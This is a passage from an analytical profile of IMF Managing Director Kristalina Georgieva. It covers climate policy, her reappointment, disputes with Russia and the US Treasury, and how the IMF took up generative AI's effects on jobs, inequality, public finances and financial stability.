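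Staff had estimated that the strategy needed 95 additional full-time posts from the IMF's own budget, but the Board funded only 70. Demand for loans from the new trust was higher than expected, and the departments involved overspent their climate budgets by about 44 percent in the first two years. Climate work took up 4.3 percent of IMF-financed spending in the 2024 and 2025 financial years. By the end of 2025 the Board had approved 26 arrangements under the trust, which in practice was a climate fund. Governments had also created it to help countries prepare for pandemics, but only Jordan's arrangement included this.

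Boston University's *Experts React* (2024) calls Georgieva "instrumental" in getting the IMF to recognise climate change as macro-critical. The experts it quotes belong to a task force that wanted the IMF to do more on climate, so they were inclined to view her favourably. The Board took the decisions, and many member governments were asking for the climate work. Still, Georgieva had named climate risks in her first statement after her selection, and the work expanded in her second year.

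Other campaigners thought the change was too shallow. The Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) argued that IMF programmes often demand spending cuts so that governments can repay their debts, which leaves less money for climate investment. Some programmes, including Argentina's, relied on income from fossil fuels.

### Reappointment in 2024 and the dispute over Russia

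Georgieva was again the only nominee when nominations closed on 3 April 2024. The IMF (2024) said she would meet the Executive Directors and that the Board hoped to decide by the end of the month. On 12 April the Board chose her by consensus for a second term starting on 1 October. Less than three years earlier, it had debated her future over the Doing Business findings.

The Board praised her "strong and agile leadership" through a series of global shocks. It cited the pandemic lending, the SDR allocation, the quota increase and an agreement to give sub-Saharan Africa a third seat on the Board. It also welcomed her emphasis on economic and financial stability. Its statement mentioned the Resilience and Sustainability Facility, through which the new trust lends, but did not use the word "climate".

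Before that second term began, Georgieva faced a dispute over Russia. The IMF had held no Article IV consultations there since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in September 2024 it prepared to resume them with a staff visit to Moscow. Finance ministers from nine northern and eastern European countries, including Poland and Sweden, protested to Georgieva that the visit would help Russia present itself as a normal economy and that Russian data were unreliable. The IMF replied that consultations are an obligation for both sides, then postponed the visit, saying it needed more preparation.

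Both sides had a point. Russia was still a member, and the treaty makes no exception for a country at war. But a review based on figures that staff could not check would have had little analytical value, and Moscow could have used it for publicity. The IMF had approved a $15.6 billion loan for Ukraine in 2023, after changing its rules so that it could lend to countries facing exceptionally high uncertainty. The Russian episode showed how little room Georgieva has to act when a group of European members opposes something the IMF's rules require.

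### The US charge of mission creep

A more serious challenge came from the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder. In April 2025 Scott Bessent, President Trump's Treasury Secretary, accused the IMF of spending too much time on climate change, gender and social issues. He repeated the charge a year later in *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement* and said the IMF must drop such "extraneous items". The Board had adopted both the climate and gender strategies, and Georgieva had announced the gender strategy with pride, according to Trends MENA's *IMF adopts plan to better account for gender gaps*.

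The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office tested part of this complaint in its 2026 report on climate. Its *Main Findings* reports no significant crowding out of other work and no meaningful effect on the quality of that work. Some staff had felt pressure to put climate first in the early years, but they described the displacement of other work as temporary and modest. When the Board discussed the report on 27 May 2026, most directors agreed with its positive assessment. A few thought climate might have displaced core work and said the office should have examined whether the strategy fitted the IMF's mandate (*The Chair's Summing Up*, IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2026).

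The evaluation is good evidence against the claim that climate work crippled the rest of the IMF, especially as that work took less than 5 percent of spending. It does not settle whether climate policy falls within the IMF's mandate, and a government that thinks it belongs elsewhere will object however little the IMF spends on it. Staff were already doing less climate work. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026) found that climate coverage in surveillance peaked in 2024 and fell by roughly 40 percent or more the next year on both of its measures. The drop coincided with the US campaign, but the timing alone does not prove that the campaign caused it.

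Bessent also wanted the IMF to be tougher on China's state-driven economic policies (Reuters, *Bessent urges IMF, World Bank to take tougher line on China*, 2025). The IMF's staff had gone further on this than Georgieva's speeches suggested. The former IMF official Mühleisen (2026) points out in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* that in their 2026 report on China, the staff judged its currency to be undervalued by 12 to 21 percent and criticised its industrial policy. They were just as blunt in their report on the United States, where they found that tariffs were hurting supply, projected government debt of 140 percent of GDP by 2031 and called the country's fiscal path a growing risk to global stability.

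Georgieva mentioned none of those findings in her speech before the spring 2026 meetings. Mühleisen wants management to cite them in public and to check whether internal review softens reports on powerful countries. Evaluators found signs of this in 2011 and 2014, before Georgieva became managing director. Her reticence may help her keep governments talking to the IMF, but it weakens public pressure, which is often the IMF's only leverage over a country that does not borrow from it.

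### The Comprehensive Surveillance Review and the second term to late 2026

The argument over the remit fed into the Comprehensive Surveillance Review, which sets priorities for the next five to ten years. Staff were to assess the work done since 2021, shorten the requirements for country reports and devise a way to decide when to enter new policy areas. They looked particularly at climate, digital money and gender. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) links the review to US criticism. The review also drew on work from before Bessent took office. Its method for choosing priorities came from a 2024 evaluation of the IMF's mandate, as the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recommendations* explains.

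The review was due before the October 2026 annual meetings in Bangkok. In July, Christian Mumssen, the IMF's strategy director, set out the review's direction in remarks published by the IMF (2026), but he did not announce a Board decision. Staff would concentrate on economic stability, fit their advice more closely to each country, and make more use of scenarios, which set out in advance what a government should do if, say, oil prices doubled. In April, Bessent had asked for more scenario work. Mumssen's five priorities for the IMF were shocks, trade and payment imbalances, debt, financial stability, and support for countries with balance-of-payments problems. Climate and gender were not on the list, although Mumssen said debt assessments for poor countries should take climate into account as a long-term pressure.

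The direction was close to what the US Treasury wanted. It also suited the circumstances, because a war in the Middle East had pushed up energy costs and governments had less money to respond than before the pandemic. In spring 2026 Georgieva's Global Policy Agenda promised loans to countries that needed them and advised governments not to let the new shock disrupt their longer-term plans.

In Bangkok, Georgieva told the governors that the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, as it had forecast a year earlier. Energy shocks were holding growth back while investment in AI was pushing it up, and the gains were uneven, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). She urged finance ministers to cut deficits and central banks to keep policy tight where inflation persisted. The meetings' programme still included a discussion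 of how to finance a green economy.

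## How AI came onto the IMF's agenda

A subject usually becomes IMF business in stages. Staff economists first publish research, which represents only their own views. The Managing Director then takes the subject up in speeches and later in the Global Policy Agenda. After that, it enters the work programme, which sets out what the Executive Board will discuss, and staff raise it with governments during surveillance. AI went through these stages between 2018 and 2026. Georgieva had the most influence in the middle stages. The analysis came from the staff, and Gita Gopinath, her first deputy until 2025, was setting out the policy questions in 2023.

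### From robots to generative AI

IMF economists were studying automation while Christine Lagarde still ran the institution. In 2018 Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna published an IMF working paper, *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, which modelled robots as a separate kind of capital that replaces workers more easily than ordinary machines do. In the model, automation raised both output and inequality. In the main version, real wages fell at first and eventually rose, though that could take generations.

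That research mostly concerned routine work. Generative AI, which produces text and images, extended the question to lawyers, managers and economists. Gopinath lectured on it in Glasgow in June 2023, and the IMF's magazine devoted its December issue to AI. In that issue, Gopinath argued for balancing innovation with regulation, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia advised governments to plan for several possible futures, depending on whether and when AI overtakes human intelligence. The IMF took up Korinek's advice two years later.

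### How the January 2024 staff note measured exposure

Georgieva's best-known figures on AI come from *Gen-AI*, a paper by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and six other economists, which the IMF published on 14 January 2024. It carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, not those of the Board or management.

The authors began with AI exposure, the degree to which the tasks of an occupation overlap with what AI can do. They used an existing index that compares 10 applications of AI with 52 human abilities. An occupation's score is in effect a weighted average:

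exposure = sum of (AI's overlap with each ability × that ability's weight in the job) ÷ sum of the weights

The weights reflect how important each ability is to the job and the level of complexity required. A high score does not show whether AI will replace the worker or help. For that, the analysis includes a measure of complementarity, based on the skills an occupation needs and its working conditions, including how serious a mistake would be.

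Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed to AI because it has become good at handling text. But few societies would let software decide a court case unsupervised, so AI is more likely to help judges work faster than to replace them. Clerical workers have much less of this protection.

Cazzaniga and colleagues counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median, and divided those occupations into high and low complementarity in the same way. They then applied the categories to employment data for 142 countries and found that about 40 percent of the world's workers were in highly exposed occupations.

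| Share of employment, percent | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Total high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging markets | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Richer countries are more exposed to AI because more of their people work in offices. In India, most workers are farmers, craftspeople or labourers, and AI can do little of their work.

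These figures show how many people work in the more exposed half of occupations, not how much of anyone's job AI can do, because the cut-off is the median occupation. If AI improved equally at everything, the 40 percent would not change. The figures also rest on the assumptions that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere and that nobody changes jobs. Complementarity depends partly on judgements about what people will accept, which may vary from place to place. Where doctors are scarce, for example, patients may welcome a consultation with AI.

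The estimates of AI's effect on incomes come from a model of the British economy that assumes labour's share of national income will fall by 5.5 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2014. If AI strongly complemented some workers but brought no large rise in productivity, total income fell by 2 percent for low earners and rose by almost 8 percent at the top. With a large rise in productivity, everyone gained, from 2 percent at the bottom to almost 14 percent at the top. Whether low earners lose income therefore depends heavily on the assumed rise in productivity. Wealth inequality grew in every scenario, because richer people own most of the assets whose returns AI raises.

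### The AI Preparedness Index

The same economists introduced the AI Preparedness Index, which scores how ready countries are to adopt AI. It covers digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, human capital and labour-market policy, and regulation and ethics. Its indicators include years of schooling, how easily people change jobs and the share of the population covered by a social safety net. Singapore, the United States and Denmark scored highest of the 125 countries.

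The IMF can use the index to tailor its advice to richer and poorer countries. Poorer countries should start with internet access and digital skills, since a modern law on AI achieves little where few people can use the technology. Richer countries should concentrate on innovation and regulation. But most of the indicators would be just as relevant to any other new technology, and rich countries do well on nearly all of them. Countries with better scores tend to have larger digital sectors, but this is weaker evidence for the index than a test of whether high scorers adopt AI faster.

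### Davos and the "tsunami"

Georgieva published a blog post about the findings just before the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. In the post, which IPS republished as *AI Will Transform the Global Economy* (2024), she gave the exposure figures correctly and explained that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit, but she left out the assumption that jobs stay as they are.

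Georgieva also wrote that AI would probably worsen overall inequality "in most scenarios". In the staff's model, this held for wealth, but wage inequality fell in the scenario where AI complemented workers only weakly. She was more hopeful about a productivity boost from AI, saying "God, how much we need it" in an interview quoted by Daily Sabah.

In Zurich on 13 May 2024, Georgieva went well beyond the research. She said AI was hitting the labour market "like a tsunami" and was likely to affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent worldwide within two years. The percentages come from the staff note, where they are a measure of overlap and not a forecast. The two-year timeframe is not in the note. Cazzaniga and colleagues gave no date for effects on jobs and called the pace of adoption "difficult to foresee". Most of the gains in their model come within about ten years,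 but that period starts when AI is adopted.

The deadline passed in May 2026. That October, Georgieva (2026) wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that there was so far "no apparent impact on the job market", although the nature of work was changing. As a forecast of visible disruption to employment, the Zurich remark was wrong about the timing. A loose reading of "affect" would make it accurate, since AI has changed the way many people work, but the word "tsunami" and her calls for governments and businesses to prepare their workers quickly suggest that she meant a larger disruption.

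In the same article, Georgieva cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employer demand had fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI while demand for people who can use AI was growing. This is compatible with her statement about the job market as a whole, because employers can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone, and the people they would have hired may find work in other occupations. The 10 percent figure does not by itself show how much of the fall AI caused.

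A slowdown in hiring would hurt young people first. The 2024 note had already raised this possibility, because many graduates start in clerical and similar jobs before moving to work that AI complements. Georgieva returned to it on a panel in Bangkok on 16 October 2026 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). She expected AI to transform or create about 10 percent of jobs and eliminate repetitive work, while people who profit from the boom would spend more on services. She said the net effect was positive, but services pay poorly, and young people who once went into routine professional jobs might end up serving coffee. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, compared this with freer trade, which made the world richer even though many factory workers lost their livelihoods.

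### From jobs to taxes and financial markets

IMF staff soon widened their research beyond employment. *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024) examined how taxes and public spending could cushion the losses and spread the gains. The same year, Gopinath told the AI for Good summit in Geneva that AI could deepen the next recession, and the IMF's main report on financial stability included a chapter on AI in capital markets. Another staff study, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), estimated that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

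The most ambitious staff project was a scenario exercise on 10–11 December 2025, organised with Korinek's research centre. Nigel Clarke, one of Georgieva's deputies, opened it, according to the programme in the IMF's *Scenario Planning Workshop on the Global Economic and Financial Implications* (2025). After a day of talks, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups for a closed-door session. They assumed that by the early 2030s AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work. In the baseline scenario, regulation, public resistance and shortages of power and skills slowed AI's spread, while in the "runaway" scenario firms adopted it almost everywhere.

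Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues published the results in April 2026 in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Productivity rose in both scenarios, but so did the pressure on public finances. Governments depend heavily on taxing wages. If income moves from wages to profits, they lose revenue just as more people need support, and taxing profits is harder because companies can move them abroad. The participants favoured taxing individual owners on their capital income over a "robot tax", and wanted benefits that do not depend on having had a job. In the more extreme cases, governments might have to consider a universal basic income.

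The authors concluded that AI was a "macro-critical transition", a label that would justify covering it in country surveillance. They wanted the IMF to track AI adoption almost in real time, and to treat AI in its global reports as a shock that could affect countries very differently. These were again the authors' views, which the Board had not adopted. The exercise could not show how likely runaway adoption is, because the participants assumed rapid technical progress.

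By then the IMF was worried about more immediate dangers. In January 2026 its forecasters warned that disappointment over AI's productivity gains could cut investment and set off an "abrupt financial market correction", quoted in PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*. In April the IMF reported that its reviews of national financial systems were covering more cyber risk, and in May it published an article on how AI was fuelling cyberattacks. AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster, so banks have less time to fix them. An attack that stopped payments or locked people out of their deposits could cause wider panic.

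In August, Georgieva spoke of "significant unknowns" about AI's future impact, including possible risks to financial stability, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026). In her October article, she wrote that the large technology companies building data centres accounted for 10 percent of new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent two years earlier. These companies also invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from them. If the developers earned less than expected, share prices could fall and losses could spread among these companies and their investors, including those abroad.

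Du (2026), writing for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that the IMF estimates this circular financing at slightly more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it backed by debt. Du also reported Georgieva's recent warning that the world economy was standing on one leg, AI. She still expects economic gains from the technology, and her October article suggested that it could add about half a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade.

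### Into the Global Policy Agenda and country advice

By April 2026, AI appeared in the documents that direct the IMF's work. *The Managing Director's Global Policy Agenda* (IMF, 2026) sets out Georgieva's promises to help redesign taxes and social protection for AI and to do more analysis of its effects on growth and inequality. She named AI, alongside climate, as a possible priority for the financial system reviews. She also wanted the IMF to lead other international institutions in using AI responsibly in its own work. The subjects listed for the *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2027 Work Program* (IMF, 2026), which covers the Board's year from May 2026, include "Digitalization and AI".

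Georgieva's influence is easiest to see in the Agenda, which she signs, and the work programme, which she proposes. She did not devise the exposure measure or run the scenario exercise. AI still had to compete for space in both documents with the war, public debt and trade imbalances.

Advice to governments is the least developed stage. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the IMF says it is building AI into its surveillance and technical assistance, but many of the examples it highlights are regional. It published articles on Latin America and Europe in 2025 and a study of sub-Saharan Africa in July 2026. For Africa, Georgieva has recommended improving the business climate and using targeted subsidies and guarantees to attract private money into AI infrastructure.

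In September 2026 she spoke to EU finance ministers in Dublin about Europe's place in the global AI race. The background paper for their meeting, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), used an IMF estimate that AI might raise Europe's productivity by about 1 percent in total over five years, or only about 0.2 percent a year.

### Safeguards and the limits of the IMF's powers

In October 2026 Georgieva began to speak more about controlling AI itself. Early in the month, she called on governments to regulate AI as well as cut their debts, in a Singapore speech covered by ABC News in *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (2026). In Bangkok she compared AI development to Formula 1. "We are racing, and the question is how do we put barriers?" she said, adding that a car that left the track should not kill anyone. She told the industry that AI might be humanity's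 biggest gift, but not if it ran people over.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was on the same panel and thought she had understated the danger. Kurtenbach quotes him describing a race at night, perhaps in cars without brakes. Clark said companies could not be the only ones making the decisions. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports that Georgieva favoured a mixture of industry self-regulation and input from key governments, and warned that the risks might exceed the opportunities without safeguards and an ethical framework. Her position is softer than a call for binding international rules, and it leaves open who would stop a company that ignored the safeguards.

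Georgieva wants regulators to use existing limits on how much banks can lend, both relative to their capital and to any one borrower, and to test whether banks could keep operating through a cyberattack. She also backs unemployment insurance, retraining, and tax systems that neither favour automation too much nor hold it back.

The IMF can press for these measures in its regular reviews and make some of them a condition of its loans. It has no comparable role in AI safety, where it cannot license models, inspect laboratories or halt the training of a dangerous system. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, also do not need its money. Georgieva seems aware of these limits. After a year and a half of US complaints about the IMF's remit, she promised in her October article that its help with AI would stay "within our core macroeconomic mandate".

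Georgieva stayed on that subject on 3 December 2026, at a conference the IMF held with China's central bank. Ge (2026), also writing for Yicai, reported that she asked whether spending on AI would push up prices before it raised productivity. Since nobody knows, she advised central banks to rely less on a single forecast and to prepare for several outcomes, much as Korinek had recommended in 2023. She doubted whether existing financial rules were strong and broad enough, particularly as more lending takes place outside banks, and said no country could solve the problem alone. She also cited Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a new technology's effects in the short run, as she had in her two-year forecast in Zurich, and underestimate them in the long run.
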